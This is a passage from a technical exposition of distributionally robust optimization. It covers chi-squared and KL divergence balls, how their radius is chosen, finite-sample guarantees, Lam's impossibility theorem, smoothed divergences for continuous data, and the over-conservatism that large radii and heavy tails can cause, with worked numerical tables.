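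| Problem | Coverage at n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 91.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Newsvendor | 77.7% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| Worst outcomes, normal mixture | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Worst outcomes, heavy tails | 46.3% | 53.1% | 66.9% |

In the last problem, the probability of an outcome larger than $t$ falls only as $t^{-3}$, and the coverage reached 94% only with 100,000 examples. Intervals from the ordinary normal approximation covered the true value in more than 94% of datasets at all three sample sizes. Duchi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to remaining optimism in the robust estimate. A ball that only reweights the observed outcomes can't account for extreme outcomes missing from the sample, so $\rho=1.35$ is a poor choice when rare large losses matter most.

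### A bound for every model at once

The limit above applies to a fixed set of models as the sample grows, but a finite-sample guarantee has to hold for every model in the set at once.

With $K$ candidate models, we can split the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among them. For 1,000 candidates, each bound may then fail with probability 0.00005. Under the normal approximation, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 3.89, and $\rho$ from 1.35 to 7.6. $\rho$ grows roughly with the logarithm of $K$. If the models vary continuously, we can approximate the whole range with a fine grid. With $d$ parameters and a spacing proportional to $1/n$, the number of grid points grows like $n^d$, so $\rho$ has to grow like $d\log n$.

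Duchi and Namkoong turn this argument into a guarantee for the robust solution $\hat\theta$. For a linear model with $d$ parameters and losses between 0 and $M$, they prove that

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\Big\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2\rho}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\ell(\theta;Z))}\Big\}+\frac{11M\rho}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-2\exp(c_1 d\log n-c_2\rho)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants. Apart from the last term, the robust solution does as well as the best compromise between a low expected loss and a low standard deviation, and nobody has to know that compromise in advance.

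The proof compares $\hat\theta$ with an arbitrary competitor $\theta$. With high probability, every model, including $\hat\theta$, has an expected loss of at most its robust risk plus a term of order $M\rho/n$. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the robust risk, its robust risk is no higher than that of $\theta$. The robust risk of $\theta$ is at most its training loss plus one standard-deviation penalty. The training loss of $\theta$ may exceed its expected loss by about the same amount as this penalty, which explains the factor of 2.

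The guarantee is valuable mainly when some good model has nearly constant losses. If the variance of the loss at $\theta^\star$ is zero, the excess risk $R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^\star)$ is of order $\rho/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. Common bounds for ERM replace the variance with $MR(\theta^\star)$, which can be far larger. For example, in linear regression with absolute loss and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss bound $M$ might be 101 because the set of candidate models is wide. The variance at $\theta^\star$ is then 0.083, while $MR(\theta^\star)$ is 50.5, about 600 times as large. Both guarantees are only upper bounds on the excess risk, so the comparison doesn't show that ERM does worse.

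The constants are also too large for setting a radius in practice. The theorem requires $\rho$ to be at least 22.4 however small the set of models, and its bound is uninformative once $\rho$ exceeds $n/11$, because the last term is then larger than $M$. In a simulation with 50 parameters, Duchi and Namkoong set $\rho$ from a similar formula, which in one setting with 1,000 examples gives $\rho\approx714$ and a radius of 0.71, too large to count as a small ball. The bound held in every run, and they acknowledge that it is conservative.

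Richer sets of models can require $\rho$ to grow as a power of $n$. For kernel methods, which fit a smooth function instead of a fixed number of coefficients, Duchi and Namkoong use a finer measure of complexity, restricted to models with small losses. For one standard class of functions, this gives $\rho$ of order $n^{1/3}$. The standard-deviation penalty then shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

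### Two median problems

Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem where the robust method provably converges faster than ERM. A variable $X$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities $(1-\delta)/2$, $\delta$ and $(1-\delta)/2$. The task is to estimate its median, which is 0, using the loss $\lvert\theta-X\rvert-\lvert X\rvert$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The expected loss is $\delta\lvert\theta\rvert$. They set $\delta=1/\sqrt n$, so the value 0 becomes rarer as the sample size $n$ grows.

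ERM returns the sample median, so if more than half of the observations are 1, or more than half are −1, it returns that value and has excess risk $1/\sqrt n$. Duchi and Namkoong show that this happens with probability at least 0.088 for every $n$ of 20 or more. The probability tends to about 0.32 as the sample grows.

The robust estimate is much more stable. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $-\theta$ when $X=1$ and $+\theta$ otherwise. The robust risk is therefore $\theta$ times an upper confidence bound for the average of a variable that is −1 when $X=1$ and +1 otherwise. The robust estimate moves from 0 towards 1 only if this bound is negative, which requires the share of 1s to exceed one half by more than $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors. The same rule applies to −1. This is like a significance test with 0 as the default. With 1,000 observations and $\rho=1.35$, the estimate moves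 only if at least 526 observations fall at one end, where we expect 484. The chance of this is below 1%, whereas ERM makes an error about 30% of the time.

Taking $\rho=3\log n$, Duchi and Namkoong bound the robust method's excess risk by $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$. This bound is of smaller order than ERM's $1/\sqrt n$. However, the excess risk in this problem never exceeds $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is informative only above roughly 330,000 observations. The direct calculation shows that the advantage appears at much smaller sample sizes.

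They call the setting contrived. Subtracting $\lvert X\rvert$ from the loss makes the variance at the true median exactly zero, but choosing that term requires knowing the median. The result doesn't depend entirely on this subtraction. With the plain loss $\lvert\theta-X\rvert$, the variance at 0 is about $1/\sqrt n$, and the general guarantee still gives an excess risk of order $n^{-3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

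A more serious limitation is that the model with the lowest variance happens to be the best one in that example. In another of their examples, $X$ is 1 with probability $(1+\delta)/2$ and −1 otherwise, so the true median is 1. The absolute loss at $\theta=0$ is always 1 and has no variance, so the robust estimate again stays at 0, which is now the wrong answer, unless the data depart significantly from an even split. The table gives the average excess risk in both problems for large $n$ and $\delta=1/\sqrt n$, in units of $1/\sqrt n$.

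| Problem | ERM | Robust, ρ = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Three values, true median 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Two values, true median 1 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

With two values, ERM usually finds the right answer but sometimes returns −1, where the excess risk is $2/\sqrt n$. The robust method almost always avoids that error, but often returns a solution with an excess risk of $1/\sqrt n$. Duchi and Namkoong present this as a sign that the method is cautious, since large losses become less frequent. On average, though, its excess risk is more than twice that of ERM.

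### Bias when the problem is smooth

In many estimation problems, the expected loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around $\theta^\star$. ERM then has an excess risk of order $1/n$, and Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust method converges at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, as long as $\rho$ is not much larger than $d\log(n/d)$. Its estimates have the same asymptotic variance as ERM's, which is generally the lowest possible. But the penalty shifts the estimates towards models whose loss has a lower standard deviation, which adds a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$.

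The bias shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, so more data do not make it negligible by comparison. Suppose we estimate the mean of an exponential distribution with mean 1, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-X)^2$. ERM returns the sample average, whose standard error is $1/\sqrt n$. Raising $\theta$ reduces the losses on the few very large observations, which lowers the standard deviation of the loss, so the robust estimate is higher than the sample average by about $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. At $\rho=1.35$ this difference is 1.16 standard errors, and the average excess risk is $1.18/n$, against $0.5/n$ for ERM. The robust method therefore requires about 2.35 times as many observations as ERM to reach the same accuracy.

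The bias vanishes if a small change in the parameters leaves the standard deviation of the loss unchanged. This happens in linear regression with squared loss and Gaussian noise, because the noise is symmetric. The robust method is then as efficient as ERM in large samples, which Duchi and Namkoong found somewhat surprising. It does not improve on ERM, however, because least squares is already essentially optimal in this setting.

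### Lam's impossibility theorem

A general result lies behind these examples. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, considers any method with a tuning parameter $\lambda$ that reduces to ERM at $\lambda=0$, where $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Ridge penalties belong to this class, and so do divergence balls (for a chi-squared ball, $\lambda$ can be $\sqrt{2r}$). The main assumption is that the estimate behaves like

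$$\hat\theta_\lambda\;\approx\;\theta^\star+\frac{W}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K,$$

where $W$ is ERM's random error, which is Gaussian with mean zero in the limit, and $K$ is a fixed direction in which the method pulls the estimate.

If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\theta^\star$, a quadratic expansion of the excess risk gives

$$n\big(R(\hat\theta_\lambda)-R(\theta^\star)\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac12 W^\top HW+\sqrt n\,\lambda\,K^\top HW+\tfrac12 n\lambda^2K^\top HK.$$

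The term $\tfrac12W^\top HW$ is the excess risk of ERM. The term in $\lambda^2$ is additional excess risk and is never negative. The term between them is noise that averages to zero for any given value of ERM's excess risk, because $W$ and $-W$ are equally likely and give ERM the same excess risk. Any $\lambda$ therefore adds both excess risk on average and noise, and these are negligible only if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the method practically ERM. In the exponential example, the $\lambda^2$ term is $\rho/2$, or 0.68, which accounts for the difference between 0.5 and 1.18.

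Lam states the conclusion in terms of second-order stochastic dominance. In the limit, the expected value of every non-decreasing convex function of the excess risk is no larger under ERM than under the robust method. A convex function gives extra weight to bad results, so even someone who especially wants to avoid a large excess risk has no reason to prefer the robust method. Where the theorem applies, DRO therefore cannot be defended as giving up some average performance for fewer bad outcomes.

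The three-point median problem is not a counterexample, because it breaks the assumptions. Its expected loss, $\delta\lvert\theta\rvert$, has a kink at the minimum and therefore no second derivative there. The ERM estimate jumps between −1, 0 and 1 instead of varying smoothly with the data. The distribution also changes with the sample size, while Lam holds it fixed. If we fix $\delta$ at 0.1, ERM errs in more than a quarter of samples of 100 observations but in fewer than 0.2% of samples of 1,000. In larger samples, both methods almost always return exactly 0, so the robust method has almost no room to improve on ERM.

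Lam's theorem can apply even with absolute loss. If $X$ had a smooth density that is positive around the median, averaging over its values would smooth out the kink in the loss, and the theorem's conditions would normally hold. The robust method has an advantage in the median example because the signal is so weak that sampling noise can hide it, which can also happen in real, finite datasets. The theorem also assumes that the number of parameters is small relative to the sample size, and it does not cover differences smaller than $1/n$. Lam therefore warns against expecting a general improvement in large, smooth problems, but accepts that robust methods can be useful elsewhere.

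### The least conservative reliable prediction

One particular divergence ball is optimal under a different criterion, which judges the reliability of the predicted loss rather than the actual loss of the chosen decision. Suppose we require the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the prediction to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ for some rate $r$. Very high predictions meet this requirement easily, so we look for the lowest predictions that meet it.

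Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solved this problem for data with finitely many possible values in *From Data to Decisions* (2017). The answer is the worst-case expected loss over a relative-entropy ball (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence) whose radius equals the required rate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z \hat P_n(z)\log\frac{\hat P_n(z)}{Q(z)}\;\le\; r.$$

The divergence takes the empirical distribution as its first argument and the candidate $Q$ as its second. Owen's empirical likelihood uses the same order, while the KL ball with exponential weights described earlier uses the reverse. This order also lets $Q$ put probability on outcomes that nobody has observed. Moving a share $a$ of the probability to such an outcome adds only $-\log(1-a)$ to the divergence, so at a radius of 0.01 the worst case can put about 1% of the probability on the worst possible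 outcome.

The direction follows from Sanov's theorem in large-deviations theory. If the data come from $Q$, the probability that the sample looks like $\hat P_n$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\|Q)}$, so the ball excludes only distributions under which the observed data would be rarer than roughly $e^{-rn}$. If a method predicts a loss below the worst-case expected loss over the ball for some sample, then some $Q$ inside the ball has a true expected loss above the prediction. Under this $Q$, similar samples occur with probability greater than $e^{-rn}$, and the prediction is too low for each of them. The method therefore fails the requirement, so no valid method can predict less than the worst-case expected loss over the ball.

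The original theorem bounds the probability of error for each decision separately. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) strengthens it by showing that, for data with finitely many possible values, the same ball also works for all decisions at once, and that every closed convex ambiguity set with the required reliability for all continuous losses contains it.

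The exponential requirement becomes stricter as the sample grows. At a constant radius of 0.00135, the prediction lies about 1.645 standard errors above the average loss with 1,000 examples and about 5.2 with 10,000, where the chance of error is roughly one in ten million. The finite-sample version is stricter still. With $m$ possible outcomes, Sanov's theorem bounds the probability that the ball misses the true distribution by $(n+1)^m e^{-rn}$. For ten outcomes, 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires a radius of 0.072, more than eight times the 0.0085 from the chi-squared approximation.

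The result does not conflict with Lam's theorem, which concerns the actual losses of decisions. The same ball can give the lowest reliable prediction and still lead to a decision with a higher expected loss than the ERM decision.

### Continuous data and smoothed balls

With continuous data, the guarantee no longer holds for all decisions at once. A continuous distribution gives every sample point probability zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\|Q)$ is infinite for every continuous $Q$, and the ball never contains the true distribution, however large its radius.

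Liu and colleagues show that this can make the predictions too low. In their counterexample, the data are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, decisions lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is continuous in both. For every radius below $\log 2\approx0.69$, the true expected loss of the chosen decision exceeds its robust prediction with probability one, whatever the sample size. The construction uses a generalisation of the fact that the numbers $\sin 1,\sin 2,\sin 3,\dots$ come arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1.

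A simpler case shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose losses range from −1 to 1 and every decision has an expected loss of 0, but for any sample, some decision has a loss close to −1 at every observed point. A ball of radius $r$ can move at most a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to an unobserved point with loss 1. The predicted loss is then about $1-2e^{-r}$, which is below the true expected loss of 0 for every $r$ less than $\log 2$. Reweighting the observed points cannot reveal the problem because the loss is close to −1 at all of them.

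To repair this, Liu and colleagues let the observed points move a little before measuring the KL divergence. Their smoothed divergence is

$$D^\varepsilon(\hat P_n,Q)=\inf\big\{\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q):\; P' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } \hat P_n\big\}.$$

The distance between $P'$ and the sample is measured by either the Wasserstein or the Lévy-Prokhorov metric. A Lévy-Prokhorov distance of $\varepsilon$ allows a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to move anywhere and the rest to move by at most $\varepsilon$. A continuous $P'$ can lie within $\varepsilon$ of the sample, so the smoothed ball can contain continuous distributions. For data in a bounded region, the required reliability then holds for all decisions at once. This requires only a mild continuity condition on the loss and places no limit on how complex the set of losses is. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards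 zero, the predictions approach the lowest that any valid method can give.

For Lévy-Prokhorov smoothing, the probability that the prediction is too low for some decision is at most

$$\Big(\frac{8}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C}e^{-rn},$$

where $C$ is the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ needed to cover the region of possible data. If the data lie between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C$ is 20, and 95% confidence with 1,000 examples requires a radius of about 0.09. In ten dimensions, with each coordinate between −1 and 1, $C$ exceeds $10^{15}$, and the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. For bounds on all models at once, Duchi and Namkoong need a radius that grows with the complexity of the models. Liu and colleagues avoid that condition, but the radius in their finite-sample bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

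## Theory of large radii: how the worst case becomes extreme

As the radius of a divergence ball grows, the worst-case distribution drops low-loss examples and puts more probability on high-loss ones. The robust risk moves towards the largest loss in the data, and the variance formula no longer describes it. Radii this large usually arise because the ball is meant to represent a real change in the distribution, and occasionally because a finite-sample bound requires them.

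### How the weight concentrates

For the five losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, the variance formula is exact up to $r=0.55$, where the weight of the smallest loss reaches zero. Beyond that radius, the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument applies to the examples that still have weight. If $m$ of the $n$ examples remain, with average loss $\bar\ell_m$ and standard deviation $s_m$, the robust risk is

$$\bar\ell_m + s_m\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}(1+2r)-1}.$$

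When $m=n$, this is the earlier formula. At $r=1$, four examples remain, with average 2.5 and variance 4.25, so the robust risk is $2.5+\sqrt{4.25\cdot1.4}=4.94$.

| Radius | Weight at loss 0 | at each loss of 1 | at loss 2 | at loss 6 | Probability of loss 6 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 60% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 3.76 | 75% | 4.94 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 4.44 | 89% | 5.55 |
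| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 100% | 6.00 |

Once the weight on the lowest loss reaches zero, the remaining losses average 2.5, so the example with loss 2, which kept its full weight at smaller radii, starts to lose weight too. The weights on the two losses of 1 reach zero at $r=1.31$. From $r=2$ onwards, the robust risk equals the largest loss. The variance formula would give 6.20 at $r=2$, which is more than any of the losses.

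The radius at which one example can take all the probability depends only on the sample size. That example then has weight $n$ and the others have weight zero, so the chi-squared divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big[(n-1)^2+(n-1)\Big]=\frac{n-1}{2}.$$

The KL divergence of the same distribution is $\ln n$. For 1,000 examples, the critical radius is 499.5 for chi-squared and 6.9 for KL. At a radius of 7, the KL worst case can therefore put all its probability on one example, while the chi-squared worst case is still spread over many. With the five losses, the KL worst case puts 85% of the probability on the largest loss at $r=1$ and all of it at $r=1.61$.

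### Effective sample size and hidden groups

A weighted average that depends on a few examples is about as noisy as an ordinary average over a small sample. Its effective sample size is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i=w_i/n$ is the probability of example $i$. This equals $m$ when the probability is spread equally over $m$ examples.

The worst-case weights normally use up the whole radius. Since the weights average to one, expanding the square in the constraint gives

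$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 = 1+2r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+2r}.$$

At $r=1$, a sample of 1,000 has an effective size of about 333. If the weights were fixed in advance and the losses were independent with equal variances, the standard error of the weighted average would equal that of an equally weighted average over 333 examples. Worst-case weights depend on the losses, so the figure is only a guide. The formula also requires the constraint to bind, which it doesn't if all losses are equal or if the worst case already puts all its weight on the largest loss. For the five losses at $r=3$, the formula would give 0.71, but the true effective size is 1.

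The radius that covers a hidden group follows from the earlier formula for a change in a group's share. If the group makes up a share $a$ of the data and every case in use comes from it, the new share is 1 and the formula gives

$$r=\frac{1-a}{2a}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+2r}.$$

Under KL the required radius is $\ln(1/a)$.

| Share of the group | Chi-squared radius | KL radius | Effective size for 1,000 examples (chi-squared) |
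|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 500 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.30 | 100 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 4.61 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 499.5 | 6.91 | 1 |

A chi-squared ball must thus have a radius of 4.5 to cover any tenth of the data, over 3,000 times the radius of 0.00135 that gives 95% confidence with 1,000 examples. The robust risk is then at least as high as the average loss on any tenth of the data. There are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 examples out of 1,000, and the ball contains the uniform distribution on every such subset, even if the examples in a subset share nothing but a high loss.

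Some high-loss examples may be errors in the data. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, and that a good model has a high loss on those examples and an equal, low loss on all the others. At $r=4.5$ the worst case raises the mislabelled examples' share of the weight from 2% to 44%, compared with 2.7% at the confidence radius. Much of the training objective then rewards fitting the wrong labels.

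The older field of robust statistics instead develops methods that reduce the influence of outliers. Kuhn and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that optimising against the best distribution in an ambiguity set, rather than the worst, recovers many of that field's estimators. "Robust" therefore describes two nearly opposite treatments of an extreme observation, and which one is appropriate depends on whether the observation is an error or a rare but genuine case.

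### A decision that jumps

The effect on a decision can be abrupt. If we use the same data as before, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, but estimate $\theta$ under absolute error, ERM returns the median, 0, with an average loss of 2.

For $\theta$ between 0 and 10, the loss is $\theta$ on the four zeros and $10-\theta$ on the last example. If $q$ is the probability of the last example, the expected loss is

$$(1-q)\,\theta+q\,(10-\theta)=10q+(1-2q)\,\theta.$$

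Below $\theta=5$ the last example has the largest loss, so the worst-case distribution gives it as much probability as the ball allows, $q=0.2+0.4\sqrt{2r}$ (or 1, if that is smaller). While $q$ is below one half, raising $\theta$ raises the robust risk, so the estimate stays at 0. Once $q$ exceeds one half, raising $\theta$ lowers the robust risk until $\theta$ reaches 5, where all five losses are equal. $q$ reaches one half at $\sqrt{2r}=0.75$, or $r\approx0.28$. There the estimate jumps from 0 to 5, and the average loss on the data rises from 2 to 5. The estimate stays at 5 for any larger radius.

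| Radius | Highest probability of the value 10 | Robust risk at 0 | Robust risk at 5 | Estimate | Average loss on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 2.8 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether the robust estimate of 5 is better than an estimate of 0 depends on the future share of tens. An estimate of 0 has an expected loss of ten times that share, while an estimate of 5 always has a loss of 5. The robust estimate therefore has the lower expected loss only if more than half of the future values are tens. If the share stays below 50%, the robust estimate is over-conservative, because it increases the expected loss to protect against a shift that doesn't happen.

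With squared error, the estimate rises smoothly from 2 to 5 instead of jumping. It reaches 5 at the same radius of 0.28, where its average squared error on the data is 25, compared with 16 for ERM.

### Why more data do not help

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) analysed balls whose radius stays fixed as the sample grows. They proved that, under a moment condition, a model's robust risk on the sample converges to its robust risk over a ball of the same radius around the true distribution. For convex losses, the robust solutions also converge under mild further conditions.

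In the estimation example, suppose that 80% of a large population has the value 0 and 20% has the value 10, and fix the radius at 0.5. With a million observations, ERM still returns 0 and the robust method still returns 5. The average loss is 2 for ERM and 5 for the robust estimate. Sampling error has practically disappeared from both, so the extra loss comes from the chosen ball.

If the radius instead shrinks with the sample size $n$, as $r=\rho/n$ with $\rho=1.35$, even a sample of five gives a radius of 0.27, just below the jump, and larger samples put it further below.

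More data limits the influence of any single observation. At a fixed radius $r$, one example can take all the probability only if the sample has at most $1+2r$ examples. But a group that makes up a share $1/(1+2r)$ of the population can still dominate the answer, however large the sample is.

Large balls also make estimation itself harder. Duchi and Namkoong study the family

$$\phi_k(w)=\frac{w^k-kw+k-1}{k(k-1)}, \qquad k>1,$$

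in which $k=2$ is chi-squared with the factor one half, and KL is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. A smaller $k$ penalises large weights less, so a ball of the same radius allows more extreme ones. In dual form the robust risk is

$$\min_\eta\;\; \eta+\big(1+k(k-1)r\big)^{1/k}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}, \qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

and calculating it requires the $k_*$-th moment of the losses above $\eta$. That is the second moment for chi-squared, the third for $k=1.5$ and the fifth for $k=1.25$. High moments depend on rare large losses, which are difficult to estimate from a sample.

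For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess robust risk of the trained model shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can achieve a faster rate over all data distributions. The last column below illustrates the reason by giving the highest probability that a one-in-1,000 event can have in a ball of radius 1.

| Divergence | Worst-case rate | Data needed to halve the error | Worst-case probability of the event |
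|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ($k=2$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 4.6% |
| $k=1.5$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 9.2% |
| $k=1.25$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much | 14% |

An event with probability 1/1,000 is absent from about 37% of samples of size 1,000. These samples cannot be distinguished from samples drawn from a population where the event never happens, yet the robust risks of the two populations differ considerably if the event causes a large loss. For events of probability $1/n$, this difference shrinks only as $n^{-1/k_*}$, so no estimator can guarantee a faster rate across all populations.

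With chi-squared balls, the error still shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but the constant depends on the radius. For large samples, the lower bound on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{r/n}$, so the sample size must grow at least in proportion to the radius to keep the same accuracy. This agrees with the effective sample size of $n/(1+2r)$.

Minimax rates describe the hardest distribution that the theorem allows. For a fixed distribution that meets certain smoothness and moment conditions, Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust estimate converges to its limit at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, even when $k$ is below 2. They also derive confidence intervals for that limit, which is the worst-case solution and may be far from the model with the lowest average loss.

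### Heavy tails and infinite worst cases

On a finite sample, the robust risk cannot exceed the largest observed loss. If the ball surrounds a fitted probability model with unbounded losses, as is common in finance, the robust risk may be infinite at every positive radius.

Let $p_t$ be the probability of a loss above $t$ under the fitted model, and suppose we move a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to losses of about $t$. The expected loss rises by roughly $\varepsilon t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence from the fitted model is about $\varepsilon\ln(1/p_t)$.

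In a heavy-tailed model, $p_t$ might fall like $t^{-\gamma}$, where the tail index $\gamma$ is smaller for heavier tails. The divergence is then about $\varepsilon\gamma\ln t$, so a radius of $r$ allows a share of roughly $r/(\gamma\ln t)$. The expected loss rises by about

$$\frac{r\,t}{\gamma\ln t},$$

which grows without limit as $t$ increases. A smaller radius only slows the growth. If $p_t$ falls like $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence used up is about $\varepsilon t$, the same as the rise in expected loss, and the worst case stays finite.

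Chi-squared penalises moving probability into the tail more heavily. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ there uses a divergence of about $\varepsilon^2/(2p_t)$, so a radius of $r$ allows a share of $\sqrt{2r\,p_t}$. Expected loss then rises by about $\sqrt{2r}\,t^{1-\gamma/2}$, and the worst case is finite when $\gamma$ is above 2, that is, when the loss has a finite variance.

Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, classify common models in this way for conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst outcomes. The same finiteness conditions apply to the ordinary expected loss.

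| Fitted model of the losses | KL ball | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | finite | finite |
| Weibull with shape below 1 | infinite | finite |
| Log-normal | infinite | finite |
| Pareto or Student t | infinite | finite if the tail index is above 2 |

Total variation and reverse KL balls give an infinite worst-case value for every model whose losses have no upper limit. Jin and colleagues also show that the worst case over a chi-squared ball can still be infinite if the risk measure is very sensitive to the tail. For example, the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials of the loss, can be finite under an exponential model but infinite over every chi-squared ball around it. They recommend choosing a divergence that suits both the model's tail and the risk measure, and they construct new divergences for cases where the standard ones fail.

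Replacing the fitted model with a sample makes the robust risk over a KL ball of fixed radius finite. But if the true losses are log-normal, it still grows without limit as the sample grows, because larger samples contain larger maximum losses.

### The cost of preventing rare events

Some decisions must satisfy a limit on the probability of failure. An electricity distributor, for example, may look for the cheapest capacity that demand exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The robust version requires the limit to hold for every distribution in the ball. For a single such constraint, this is equivalent to imposing a stricter limit under the central distribution alone, as Kuhn and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

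The formula for a group's share gives the stricter limit for chi-squared. A failure probability of $p$ can rise to $p+\sqrt{2r\,p(1-p)}$ within the ball, so for small $\alpha$ the central distribution must have a failure probability below about $\alpha^2/(2r)$. For KL, the limit is roughly $\alpha e^{-r/\alpha}$. The exact limits at a radius of 0.1 are as follows.

| Permitted failure probability | Required under chi-squared | Required under KL |
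|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 116 | 1 in 372 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 202,000 | 1 in $7\times10^{46}$ |

*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) again uses a fitted model as the central distribution. It derives how the cost of the best decision grows as the permitted failure probability shrinks, in problems where greater reliability requires more capacity. With an exponential tail, the necessary capacity is proportional to the logarithm of one over the failure probability. A chi-squared ball in effect squares the permitted failure probability, which doubles that logarithm and so roughly doubles the capacity. With a heavy tail, the capacity is a power of one over the failure probability, so the chi-squared ball squares the capacity, apart from constants.

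KL balls require far more capacity. Even with an exponential tail, the capacity grows like $r/\alpha$ instead of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, an exponential difference that arises at every positive radius.

Deo and Murthy also simulated a network in which five factories supply 50 distribution centres, with a KL radius of 0.1. With light-tailed demand, robustness raised the cost by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2%. With heavy-tailed demand, the increases were 235% and 9,067%. A radius of 0.1 is modest by other standards, since it isn't enough to raise a group's share of the data from 20% to 40%. Whether a ball is large therefore depends on the rarity of the events that determine the decision.

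A divergence that grows exponentially with the weight avoids most of this cost. For $\phi(w)=(w-1)^2e^w$, the robust decisions in the simulation have costs of about the same order of magnitude as the ordinary ones at all reliability levels. Such a ball keeps costs down by excluding large increases in the probability of rare events, so it offers little protection if such an increase occurs.

### When a large ball is the right choice

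A large ball can still be appropriate when the distribution really does change. If the share of tens in the estimation example rises to 80%, the ERM estimate has an expected loss of 8 and the robust estimate has an expected loss of 5. Duchi and Namkoong defend the fixed-radius approach on these grounds. They cite speech recognition systems that perform well on average but are inaccurate for people with minority accents. The worst-case expected loss over a ball of radius $(1-a)/(2a)$ bounds the expected loss on every group with a share of at least $a$, without anyone having to identify the groups or label their members. When the ball is centred on a sample, the bound applies to the groups' training losses, and bounding their expected losses also requires an allowance for sampling error.

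In some cases, the robust solution recovers a sensible answer. Suppose the data come from several populations with different means and the same Gaussian noise, and we estimate a number or vector under squared error. If we replace the divergence ball with the set of all subpopulations above a minimum share, then as that share goes to zero, the robust estimate tends to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any population mean. With means of 0 and 10 and shares of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 1 and the limit is 5. Someone who knew the groups and wanted to protect the worst-off one would choose the same estimate, but the method does not use group labels.

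A large ball need not change the target. Duchi and Namkoong consider linear regression in which the linear model is correct and the noise has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The true coefficients then minimise the probability of a loss above any given level. No reweighting based on the size of the loss can therefore make other coefficients preferable, so the true coefficients minimise the robust risk at every radius. The robust estimate from a finite sample may still be less precise than the least-squares estimate. Over-conservatism of the kind seen in the estimation example arises when the best answer differs across parts of the population and one model must fit them all.

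The objection to large balls is strongest when the expected change is specific. The ball covers changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, including changes in how the outcome depends on the input. In medical data, for example, the worst case may give extra statistical weight to patients with unusual outcomes but not to others with the same symptoms. If only the mix of symptoms changes between hospitals, the weights of all patients with the same symptoms should change by the same factor, so most of the ball is irrelevant. Duchi and Namkoong suggest developing versions limited to changes in the inputs. They also consider the lack of guidance on choosing the divergence and radius to be the most important limitation of their approach.

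### Examples that nobody observed

The same ball can be too small in another respect, because even the largest chi-squared or KL ball only reweights the observed examples.

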